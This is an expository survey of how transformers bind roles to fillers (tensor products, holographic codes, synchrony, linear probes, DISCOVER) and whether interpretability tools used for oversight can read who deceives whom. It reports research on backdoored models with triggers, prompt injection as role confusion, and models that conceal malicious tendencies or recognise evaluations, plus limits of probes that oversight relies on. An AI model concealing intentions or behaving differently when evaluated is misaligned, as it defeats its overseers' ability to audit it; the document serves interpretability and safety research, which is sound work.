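# Role-filler binding in transformers and whether oversight tools can read it

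## What role-filler binding is and why an auditor needs it

Role-filler binding is the way a system records which thing fills which role in a situation. It distinguishes "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a problem with overseeing an AI system by reading its internal state. Both sentences use the same four concepts (model, user, plan, deceive), but the risk is very different. If the first describes what is happening inside a deployed language model, the developer has an emergency, whereas the second would mean that the model has noticed an attempt to trick it, which is roughly what the developer would want.

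A *role* is a slot in a structure, such as the deceiver or the victim, and a *filler* is whatever occupies it. A *binding* links a filler to its role, or an attribute to its entity. A *minimal pair* is two inputs that share their words or concepts and differ only in the binding. Experiments on binding rely heavily on minimal pairs because a tool cannot tell the two inputs apart by vocabulary alone.

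A readout without bindings is a *bag of concepts*, a list of the active concepts that leaves out how they relate. A network could end up with only a bag if it stored each concept as a vector (a long list of numbers) and each situation as the sum of its concepts' vectors. Addition ignores order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make this point with small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences. The networks do this perfectly, so they must store more than a bag of concepts.

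One could fix the bag by making "user as deceiver" a concept with its own vector. Zhang and McCoy object that natural language would then need far too many concepts, and that the code would lose the connection between the user who deceives and the user who is deceived. They favour the tensor product, which builds each combination from reusable parts by multiplying a filler's vector with a role's vector. An auditor needs a way to read bindings in general, rather than a detector for a single proposition, because nobody knows in advance which proposition will matter. The victim could be the developer, another AI system, or a customer who appears in the transcript only by first name.

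This is a practical problem because some oversight tools produce lists of words, which don't show who is doing what to whom. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say. In the paper's safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in these lists when the model's output gave no sign of them, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared for a model disposed to write malicious code. But the lens also picked up a model's recognition that some search results contained a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads. In that case the trick was the outsider's, not the model's. In the malicious-code test, the researchers already knew who was tricking whom because they were studying a model with a known flaw.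 An auditor of an ordinary deployed model doesn't know this in advance.

### Attributes, semantic roles and standing

The simplest bindings tie an entity to an attribute. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", "tall" has to stay tied to Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, compare this to how a person sees a red square and a blue circle rather than a blur of colours and shapes. Experimenters like these bindings because they can generate thousands of such prompts with clear right answers.

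Binding a participant to a semantic role means representing who did what to whom. Linguists call the one who acts the *agent* and the one acted on the *patient*. Word order doesn't reliably show which is which. In "the nurse was treated by the doctor", the nurse comes first and is the grammatical subject, but the doctor is the agent. A tool that had only learned to pick the first noun as the agent would do very well on active sentences and fail on passive ones. Dawlah and colleagues guard against this by writing every test item in four versions, with the target as agent or patient and in first or second position, and by repeating the test across several sentence constructions.

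The most important bindings for safety tie a party to a standing, such as principal or adversary. A *principal* is a party whose instructions the model should act on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists Claude's principals as itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and the model should follow the higher authority when they conflict. An *adversary* is a party that the model takes to be working against it or its principal. A party's standing is rarely stated explicitly, so the model has to infer it and may mistake a safety tester for an attacker or an attacker for a principal.

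A participant's semantic role does not determine their standing with the model. A tester paid by the developer to trick the model is the agent of a deception, but may still be someone whose instructions count. A newspaper story about fraud has agents and patients, but none of them has any standing with the model that summarises it. So even when a tool correctly reads "the user is the one deceiving", an auditor still doesn't know whether the model treats the user as an adversary.

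Chat systems use the word "role" in another sense. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, with labels that mark each stretch as system (the standing instructions), user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. These labels, called *speaker roles*, show where the text came from, whereas agent and patient are slots in what the text describes. OpenAI (2024) noted in the first version of its Model Spec that the application always sets these labels and the model never generates them. An auditor can therefore read them directly from the transcript.

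A speaker label does not determine a text's standing, or guarantee that the model attributes the text to the labeled source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that speaker roles carry different amounts of authority, with system text outranking user text and tool output meant to inform the model but never command it. Yet an honest customer and a thief both type under the user label, so the label does not distinguish their standing. The paper also reports that text in the style of one speaker role tends to register inside the model as that role, even under a different label. Because the transcript shows only the label, an auditor has to look inside the model to learn which source it perceives and what standing it grants.

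### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. It then processes the input in stages called *layers*, each of which reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Qwen3-32B, the model that Bogdan and Lindsey mainly study, has 64 layers. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to predict the next token. Researchers call the vectors inside a running network its *activations*.

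Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer takes the residual stream h and computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any binding between two words depends on it.

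Attention works through units called heads. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query is like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the contents filed under that entry. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at each available position, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then sums the values in proportion to those weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the prompt "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. The tall one is named", a query for tallness at the last position could match a key in Alice's sentence, and the value there could lead the model to predict "Alice" as the next word. Experiments are needed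 to establish whether models do it this way.

In models that generate text, attention reaches only backwards. In "the model plans to deceive the user", the vector at "model" is therefore the same whether the plan turns out to be to deceive or to help. Any record that the model is the deceiver must be at a later position, so an auditor has to work out where to read as well as how. Zhang and McCoy, for example, read their language models at the full stop, because earlier work had found that the vector there captures the content of the preceding sentence.

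### Probes, interventions and their controls

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 safety study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They built a detector by taking the average activation for a "yes" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous and subtracting the average for a "no". It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99 percent, on a measure where chance is 50. But the researchers say the score was high because the two groups of inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

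A probe therefore needs a control. One standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. When the question is where the text came from, a stronger check is to hold the text constant. Ye and colleagues put the same web text under each speaker role, so the probe cannot infer the role from the content. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect prompt injections, uses the same design, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation.

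Probes only read. The other three methods change something inside the model and measure what happens.

*Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and McCoy give a model the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They then copy in the activation at one layer and position from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor". If the model then answers "linguist", the copied activation carried that information in a form that affects the output. But this patch brings in a new word along with its binding. Bogdan and Lindsey avoid this by swapping two characters in the source prompt, so that every name and trait is still present and only the pairing changes.

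*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The textbook case is refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, compared average activations on prompts that a model refuses with those on matched prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of the difference vector v to the residual stream makes refusals more likely, and removing v makes them less likely. Any large enough push will change something, so Dawlah and colleagues compare a push along the doctor's agent direction, for example, with pushes of exactly the same size along a random direction and along a direction fitted after scrambling the training signal. A further control uses the agent direction of a person who is not in the sentence, such as a chef. This control is the most informative because the vector comes from the same procedure, but the chef has no role in the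 sentence to change.

*Ablation* removes a direction or a whole subspace. For a single direction w, the operation replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves nothing along w and everything at right angles to it intact. In their safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens when a model recognised an evaluation. When they ablated those representations, malicious tendencies sometimes surfaced that the model had otherwise concealed. Cutting pieces out of a network can also just break it, so the matched control removes a random subspace of the same size. Dawlah and colleagues add a comparison task, in which the model has to say which participant fits a professional cue, and look for damage that falls on binding in particular. A null result is hard to interpret, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold the same information in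 a second place.

### Decodable, used, reliable

Any result about binding raises three questions. Can a tool decode the binding from the activations? Does the model use the binding that the tool decodes? Is the tool's reading still correct for new entities, new phrasings and deliberately misleading inputs?

Being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects with high accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap in a language model. It splits a true/false probe into smaller features and removes groups of them. When the selection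 took into account how active the features were, removing them flipped the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter may not need to establish whether the model uses the information the filter decodes, since its job is to raise an alarm rather than explain a mechanism. That seems right as long as the decodable record agrees with the one the model acts on. It would be worrying if the two differed and the tool kept reporting that the user is the deceiver while the model acted on the opposite.

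A probe can be highly accurate on pairs of people it was trained on and still fail on new ones. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to tell agent from patient at the end of a sentence. On Qwen3.6-27B, the probes were right 98.9 percent of the time on pairs that also appeared in the training data, but only 28.3 percent of the time on a pair left out of it, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers attribute the reversal to the probing set-up. Reading at the word for the person instead gave 59.4 percent accuracy on new pairs, which is better than chance but far too low for an audit.

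When an input is misleading, a correct reading of the model may not match the facts. Suppose an attacker fools a model into treating the attacker as its principal. A tool that faithfully reads the model should then report "principal", although that is false, because the auditor needs to know about the model's mistake. The experimenter therefore cannot score the tool against the facts alone, and needs independent evidence, usually from the model's behaviour, of how the model interpreted the situation.

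## Connectionist theories of binding and what they imply for reading a network

The probes that failed on new pairs of people ran into a problem that cognitive scientists have argued about since the 1980s. Some had begun to model the mind with *connectionist* networks, in which simple units pass activity to one another along weighted links, as in today's neural networks. Critics objected that these networks had no good way to record who did what to whom. Some researchers replied with explicit schemes for storing such bindings in patterns of activity. Each scheme specifies where a binding would sit in a network and which operation would recover it, which also implies something about what an auditor's tool could read.

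### The challenge from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property *systematicity*. Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book would lack it, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, and that the obvious explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement. In their view, connectionist networks had no such arrangement of parts, because one unit could excite another but could not be part of it in the way that the word "John" is part of the sentence.

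Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the reply that a network could have features such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. This works for a single event, but it gives "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-as-patient doesn't show whether she is loved or hated. More specific features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences, an objection that Zhang and McCoy also raise. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

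Systematic language models would be easier to audit, because one reading procedure can cover many propositions only if the model builds them from the same parts. If a model represented each proposition as an unstructured whole, an auditor would need a separate detector for each one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the structure of a representation cause the system's behaviour. They would not count a machine as a symbolic system if it held well-formed symbols but ran without regard to their structure. Their requirement anticipates the distinction between bindings a tool can decode and bindings the model uses.

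They accepted that one could build a network to run a symbolic program, but held that the network would then be only the hardware and the program would be the real theory of the mind. The connectionists who replied wanted a network that handled structure and still worked in the connectionist way, with many units jointly representing each thing.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a general recipe. It begins by giving every filler and every role its own vector. The binding of a filler f to a role r is their *tensor product*, written f ⊗ r, which contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

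M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The result is a *tensor product representation* (TPR). For example, let the fillers be model = (1, 0) and user = (0, 1), and let the roles be agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The fillers and roles can use the same numbers because they belong to separate spaces. Each product is a 2×2 matrix whose rows correspond to the filler's numbers and whose columns correspond to the role's. For "the model deceives the user", model ⊗ agent has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and user ⊗ patient has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

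To find out who fills a role, one multiplies the matrix by that role's vector. Smolensky calls this operation *unbinding*.

| | "The model deceives the user" | "The user deceives the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the four vectors | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Sum of the tensor products | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Matrix multiplied by the agent vector | (1, 0), which is the model | (0, 1), which is the user |

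The plain sums are equal, so no tool could recover the deceiver from them. The matrices differ, and a single multiplication recovers the deceiver from either one.

This example is unusually clean because the agent and patient vectors are at right angles. Suppose instead patient = (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but points partly in the same direction as agent. The matrix for "the model deceives the user" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the model vector plus 0.6 times the user vector, so some of the patient's filler has leaked into the reading for the agent. Smolensky shows that the size of the leak depends on the angle between the two role vectors and on their relative lengths.

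Reading with a different vector, which Smolensky calls an *unbinding vector*, removes the leak. This vector must give 1 when multiplied with agent and 0 when multiplied with patient. The vector (1, −0.75) does this, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by it gives (1, 0), which is the model alone. Smolensky proves that exact unbinding is always possible when the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

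An auditor who has found the direction for "agent" may therefore get the wrong answer by reading along it. In the example the leak is harmless, because 1 is larger than 0.6. But if the network stored the user twice as strongly as the model, the reading would be (1, 1.2), and the auditor would name the victim as the deceiver. To correct for this, the auditor would also need to know the directions for "patient" and any other roles involved.

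The correction also magnifies any random noise in the matrix by a quarter, because the unbinding vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25. If the two role vectors overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, the unbinding vector would be about seven times as long as the agent vector. Exact unbinding would still be possible in theory, but small errors in the activations could make the result unreliable.

#### The cost in numbers

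The obvious drawback of tensor products is their size. Binding a filler of 500 numbers to a role of 20 numbers takes 10,000 numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) calculate that storing parse trees five levels deep, using vectors of 128 numbers, takes about 30 billion numbers.

Exact unbinding also limits the number of roles, because a space of N dimensions has room for only N linearly independent vectors. Beyond that the code gets noisier but doesn't fail all at once. Smolensky calculates what happens if one picks role vectors of length 1 at random. The average leak from one role into another is about

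√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

With 100 dimensions for the roles, each leak is about 0.08 times the strength of the correct filler, so the leaks would add up to its full strength at around 13 bindings. With 10,000 dimensions this happens at around 126 bindings, so a hundredfold increase in dimensions gives roughly ten times the capacity. Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of all the leaks, whereas in practice some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel.

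#### Several events at once

A more serious problem for an auditor is that tensor products alone don't solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky points out that storing the pairs *ab* and *cd* together, with only "first" and "second" as roles, gives the same result as storing *ad* and *cb*. Suppose that in a transcript an attacker deceives the model and the model deceives the user as a result. If the only roles are "deceiver" and "deceived", the sum contains the attacker and the model as deceivers, and the model and the user as deceived. The sum would be the same if the attacker had deceived the user and the model had deceived itself. An auditor could therefore read all four bindings correctly and still not know whether the model had deceived the user.

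More specific roles solve this problem. Smolensky describes codes in which an element's role is defined by its neighbour, so that *a* fills the role "comes before *b*". Similarly, the model could fill the role "deceiver of the user". Roles can also have internal structure. In one early network that Smolensky analyses, the role "agent of loving" is the product of a vector for the verb and a vector for "agent", which avoids the explosion of separate features that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. What an auditor can recover therefore depends on which roles the network uses, and nobody can work that out from the mathematics.

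A network could use tensor products without containing a visible matrix. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a version in which a further linear step flattens the matrix into an ordinary vector, stretching and rotating it. The resulting numbers look like any other activations, but their geometry can preserve the structure. McCoy and colleagues test whether trained language models have this structure by fitting equations of this form to the models' activations.

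### Codes that keep a fixed width

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, wanted to store nested structures without the growth in size. Plate's method replaces the tensor product with *circular convolution*, which combines two vectors of n numbers into another vector of n numbers. One can think of it as making the full matrix of products and then adding up the entries along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. If the vectors are c and x, then entry j of the result is

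t_j = c₀x_j + c₁x_(j−1) + … + c_(n−1)x_(j−n+1)

where the count starts again from the end whenever an index falls below zero. With the vectors from the first example, "the model deceives the user" becomes (2, 0) and "the user deceives the model" becomes (0, 2). The sentences remain distinct although each now takes up two numbers instead of four.

Because of the compression, unbinding is only approximate. Convolving the stored vector with a reordered version of the role vector returns the filler plus noise from the compression and from every other pair in the store. Plate therefore adds a *clean-up memory*, a list of all the vectors the system uses, and replaces the noisy result with the closest match in the list. The method also requires vectors whose entries look random and, in practice, number in the hundreds or thousands.

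In one simulation Plate stored "Mark ate the fish" in a vector of 512 numbers and asked for the agent. The closest match was Mark, with a similarity of 0.62, ahead of John at 0.47 and Paul at 0.41. John and Paul scored fairly high because their vectors, like Mark's, included the features of a person. Plate then stored "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", again in 512 numbers, and asked directly who ate. Mark still came first, but at 0.27, with Paul at 0.23 and Luke at 0.22. Someone relying on this reading would know that a person ate the fish but could hardly be confident which person. The result is stronger if the inner sentence is first extracted and cleaned up, and then asked for its agent.

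The number of pairs such a store can hold grows roughly in proportion to the length of the vector. Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items, or about 60 bits of information. Pence and colleagues say the noise grows with √(N/d) for N bindings in d numbers. With a thousand bindings in 128 numbers, the signal would be about 36 percent as large as the noise.

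Order can also get lost in nested structures. Circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" have the same code. Using separate role vectors for each verb mostly avoids the confusion, but Plate notes that it can return when a verb appears inside another instance of itself. An auditor might meet this case in a sentence about one party deceiving another about who deceived whom. Plate also describes variants of convolution that depend on order.

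In Plate's code, the binding of a role to a filler has, on average, no similarity to either of them, so the vector for "Mark as agent" doesn't point towards "Mark". If a language model stored bindings this way, a tool that looked for the direction of each word could miss a stored binding completely. Plate mentions that one can add the fillers back in to make the whole resemble its parts. A tool looking for words would then find the added fillers, but it would still miss the bindings, which specify the role each filler has.

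### Binding by synchronous firing

Another proposal, from neuroscience, binds roles to fillers by timing instead of multiplication. Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that neurons could mark features as belonging together by firing at the same moment. To represent "the model deceives the user", the units for "model" and "agent" would fire together, those for "user" and "patient" would fire together slightly later, and the cycle would repeat. Swapping the deceiver and the victim changes only the timing and requires no new units or extra dimensions.

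In *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) used synchronous firing to build a network that reasons with rules. Their system encodes millions of facts and rules using simple, slow, neuron-like elements. A rule such as "if someone buys a thing, they own it" can work by making the unit for "owner" fire in step with the unit for "buyer", and therefore in step with the unit for whoever is buying. Hummel and Holyoak's model of how people draw analogies also uses synchronous firing to tie the participants in a story to their roles.

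Synchrony limits how many entities can be kept separate. Each needs its own moment in the cycle, so the number depends on how long the cycle lasts and how precisely the neurons keep time. If a cycle lasted 25 milliseconds and neurons had to fire 5 milliseconds apart to stay distinct, five entities would fit. The cognitive scientist Bradley Love also objected, in a paper for the 1998 NIPS conference on neural networks, that synchrony doesn't distinguish the slot from its filler, because firing together has no direction. Love also considered it poorly suited to complex nested bindings, where a whole proposition has to fill a role in another.

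When synchrony carries a binding, averaging the activity over a whole cycle destroys it. An observer would find "model", "user", "agent" and "patient" all active and have no way to pair them up. A transformer has no firing times, since it computes each activation once for a given layer and token. Token positions are the nearest equivalent. If a model marks the deceiver in its activations at one token and the victim in those at another, a tool that averages activations over the sentence may lose the pairing.

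### What a linear probe can learn

Tensor products make it possible to say precisely when a linear probe should work on new entities. Suppose that a network stores each sentence as a matrix M, and an auditor wants to know whether the doctor is the agent. Let u be the unbinding vector for the agent role. Multiplying M by u gives the agent's filler, and the dot product with the doctor's vector then measures how closely that filler matches the doctor:

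score = doctorᵀ M u

This is a weighted sum of the entries in M. The weight on the entry in row i and column j is the doctor's i-th number times the j-th number of u. The doctor's vector and u are the same for every sentence, so the weights are constant. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum with constant weights, so it can learn to detect "the doctor is the agent" without error. The same is true after the linear flattening that McCoy and colleagues describe, provided the flattening keeps the relevant information, because a linear function of a linear function is linear.

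Now suppose the auditor wants a probe that takes any entity e and determines whether it is the agent. The score becomes eᵀ M u, where both e and M change from case to case, so each term multiplies a number from the entity's vector by a number from the sentence's matrix. A linear probe can't compute these products because it only adds a weighted sum of the entity's numbers to a weighted sum of the sentence's numbers.

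The deception sentences are enough to prove that this fails. There are four combinations:

- The entity is the model, and the sentence is "the model deceives the user". The correct answer is yes.
- The entity is the user, and the sentence is "the user deceives the model". The correct answer is yes.
- The entity is the user, and the sentence is "the model deceives the user". The correct answer is no.
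- The entity is the model, and the sentence is "the user deceives the model". The correct answer is no.

A(e) is the entity's contribution to the probe's score, and B(M) is the sentence's contribution. The two "yes" cases together contain each entity once and each sentence once, and so do the two "no" cases, so the two pairs must have equal total scores, whatever weights the probe has learned. If both "yes" cases scored above some threshold and both "no" cases scored below it, the "yes" total would be higher. So no linear probe gets all four right, even with unlimited training data. This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of something a linear classifier can't learn.

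A probe that does very well on familiar names may therefore have learned separate facts, such as what the activations look like when the doctor is the agent and the nurse is the patient. Those facts need not apply to a plumber. This could help explain why the probes that Dawlah and colleagues trained failed on a pair of people who weren't in the training data, but it can't be the whole explanation, because those probes did worse than guessing.

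An auditor could get around the problem in at least two ways. One is to train a linear map that outputs the agent's vector, instead of a yes or no, and then compare the output with the vector of each party in the transcript. Unbinding a fixed role is a linear operation, so a linear map is enough for that step, and the comparison supplies the missing multiplication. But the training data must cover many different fillers. If every training sentence is about a doctor and a nurse, the data don't determine what the map does with a plumber. The method also assumes that the network uses one rule to bind every filler, which is what is in doubt.

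The other way is to read an entity's role at the entity's own token position. Smolensky observes that many connectionist networks keep a separate pool of units for each role, so that a pattern's location binds it to its role. Token positions in a transformer could also be used for binding. If the model added the same "agent" direction at the position of whichever entity is the agent, a linear probe for that direction would work on every entity, with no multiplication. However, a transformer that only attends backwards can't mark the doctor's role at the word "doctor" in "the doctor was treated by the nurse", because the words that determine the role come later. Dawlah and colleagues' probes at the word for the person did only a little better than chance on new pairs.

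### Attention as a form of binding

Some researchers doubt that ordinary networks bind well. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that networks generalise less flexibly than people because they can't dynamically bind information that is spread across the network. A network has to separate its raw input into entities, keep each entity's features apart from the others', and combine entities into structures it hasn't met before. On their account, a weakness at any of these stages would leave a network dependent on combinations it saw in training.

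Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, is more optimistic about transformers, arguing that attention already performs a soft version of what Smolensky and Plate designed by hand. A key represents a role, and its value represents the filler. A query is a request for the filler of a particular role, and the attention weights carry out the unbinding. The residual stream adds up the results, as a TPR adds up its bindings.

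Suppose soft unbinding uses the earlier vectors agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0.6, 0.8) as keys, with the model and the user as their values and no scaling step. A query equal to the agent vector scores 1 against the agent key and 0.6 against the patient key. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 60 percent on the model and 40 percent on the user, which is a poor reading. If the query is ten times as long, the scores become 10 and 6, and the user's share falls below 2 percent. A longer query can therefore suppress the leak without an unbinding vector, but this depends on the softmax, a nonlinear step that a linear probe doesn't have. A model could read its own bindings cleanly even when a probe along the agent direction gets a mixture of the two values.

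Dhayalkar gives three conditions for the analogy to hold. The keys should be nearly orthogonal, each query should put most of its weight on a few positions, and normalisation should keep the geometry consistent. Trained models meet these conditions only partly. Heads often perform several functions at once, attention may spread over many tokens, and each layer mixes in more context. Dhayalkar suggests that this explains why language models sometimes confuse variables or give inconsistent answers to logically related prompts.

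The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so its evidence that models work this way is indirect. The analogy is also imperfect, because a TPR adds the bindings together and stores them in one place, while attention keeps a key and its value together by computing both from the same token position, and adds up the values only when a later token attends to them. The binding may therefore never exist as a single vector that an auditor could read. If no head has yet looked up who deceived whom, the residual stream at the end of the sentence might not contain the answer, even if the model would answer correctly when asked. Researchers have tested one way a model could do this lookup in experiments on *binding IDs*, abstract tags that a model attaches to both an entity and its attribute.

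### Designs with binding built in

If trained networks bind unreliably, or in ways that are hard to read, one response is to build the operation into the architecture. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, replace ordinary attention with a version that works on tensor products. Each object O is a sum of roles multiplied by fillers, such as colour with yellow and shape with triangle. To find the yellow object, the mechanism gives each object the weight

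rᵀ O f

where r is the vector for "colour" and f is the vector for "yellow". This is the same three-way product that a general test for "the named entity is the agent" requires. The mechanism then extracts another property of the matching object, such as its shape, transforms it, and binds the result to a new role.

The researchers tested this on a task in which the network has to copy one property from one object to another and leave the other properties unchanged. They left certain combinations out of the training data, which might include squares and red objects but no red squares. On the omitted combinations, a single layer of TPR-Attention made smaller errors than either a ResNet (a common type of network with skip connections) or a single layer of ordinary attention. It also did substantially better when the researchers made two of the properties interact, which is usually harder.

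These results support the view that ordinary attention doesn't automatically learn general binding, at least in one layer and with limited training. They don't show that large language models have the same weakness. The researchers supplied the roles and fillers by hand, and they warn that the advantage might disappear in networks with many layers. Such a design would help an auditor because its role vectors are explicit, so the auditor wouldn't have to estimate the agent direction from examples and worry about information leaking in from the patient role. But if the network had to learn its own roles, as a language model would, the auditor would again have to work out what each role meant.

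Pence and colleagues address the amount of storage needed. Their *Orthogonal Subspace Carving* gives each filler several vectors instead of one. To bind the filler to a set of roles, it removes each vector's components along those roles, then takes the tensor product of what remains. With p vectors of length d, the memory has a fixed size of dᵖ numbers, however deeply the structure is nested. For a signal of 1, the noise from N stored items is √((N − 1)/dᵖ). With three vectors of 32 numbers per filler, a thousand items would produce noise of about 0.17, compared with nearly 3 in the 128-number store.

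The design does not allow unbinding, because removing part of a vector destroys information that no later step can restore. One can test whether a particular binding is present, but can't directly read out which bindings are there. Pence and colleagues reply that this loses little, since the older schemes also end by comparing a noisy result with a list of known items. The limitation is acceptable for an auditor who wants to know which of the four parties in a transcript the model has recorded as the deceiver, because four tests would answer the question. The design would be much less useful for finding a threat that nobody had thought to put on the list.

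## Fitting role-filler equations to language model activations

TPR-Attention's designers built tensor products into it. McCoy and colleagues (2026) investigate whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent through training alone. Their method, DISCOVER, fits a tensor product equation to a trained network's activations, then checks whether the network still works when the equation's output replaces those activations. McCoy and other co-authors introduced the method in 2019 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The 2026 paper extends it to large language models.

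### How the fitting works

Take a small network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore record which letters were in the list and where they were. DISCOVER tests a guess about how it does so, in four steps:

1. The experimenter writes each input as role-filler pairs. Here the fillers are letters and the roles are positions, so Q M Z might become Q in first place, M in second and Z in third.
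2. The experimenter builds a *tensor product encoder*, a simple model with one vector f for each filler and one vector r for each role. It computes W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where W turns the matrix of products into a vector of the right length and b is a constant.
3. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the output is as close as possible to the network's own vector. The network itself doesn't change.
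4. For lists that were not in the training data, the experimenter computes the vector from the equation and gives it to the network's original decoder. If the decoder still writes the correct reversed list, the equation has captured what the decoder needs.

The guess about roles can be wrong. For the reversing network, counting positions from the right gave a nearly perfect fit and counting from the left gave a poor one, although both schemes have six roles. Counting from both ends at once worked for at least 99.98 percent of lists in each of ten trained copies of the network. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a bag of concepts, worked badly for the reversing network but fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

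### Two ways to measure the fit

*Substitution accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the network gives a completely correct output when it runs on the equation's vectors. *Variance explained*, or R², measures how close those vectors are to the real ones:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

A perfect copy scores 1, and using the average activation for every input scores 0.

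An equation can score higher on one measure than on the other. Zhang and McCoy fitted equations to six toy networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and found an average substitution accuracy of 99.97 percent. In one reversing network it was 100 percent, but the equation explained only 83 percent of the variance. The other 17 percent may have been noise or information that reversing a list doesn't require. Substitution accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities because it tests only one task. Even an equation that explained 99 percent of the variance could leave out a model's record of who is deceiving whom, if that record made up the other 1 percent.

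For real language, Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object. The equations explained 90 to 94 percent of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. For three language models, Zhang and McCoy used the last-layer activation at the full stop, and the equations explained 74 percent of the variance in GPT-OSS-20B, 71 percent in Qwen3-8B and 64 percent in OLMo-2-13B. They suggest that the language models score lower because they aren't trained to represent the sentence at the full stop. They don't report substitution accuracy for these sentence vectors.

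These sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, and the equation included a term for each. Apart from fitting errors, the part it left unexplained must therefore depend on combinations of words. For instance, a model might represent something about a judge calling a spy that isn't the sum of "judge as subject", "call" and "spy as object". A model's representation of a situation as suspicious could well depend on such combinations.

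### Seven language models at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues also examined the vector at the full stop in seven open-weight language models, at five layers of each. Language models have no decoder that works from this vector alone, so the researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding sentence from it. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the reconstructions were perfect at every layer tested, from both the real vectors and those computed from the equation. The vector at the full stop therefore contains enough information to distinguish "the captain helped the baker" from "the baker helped the captain".

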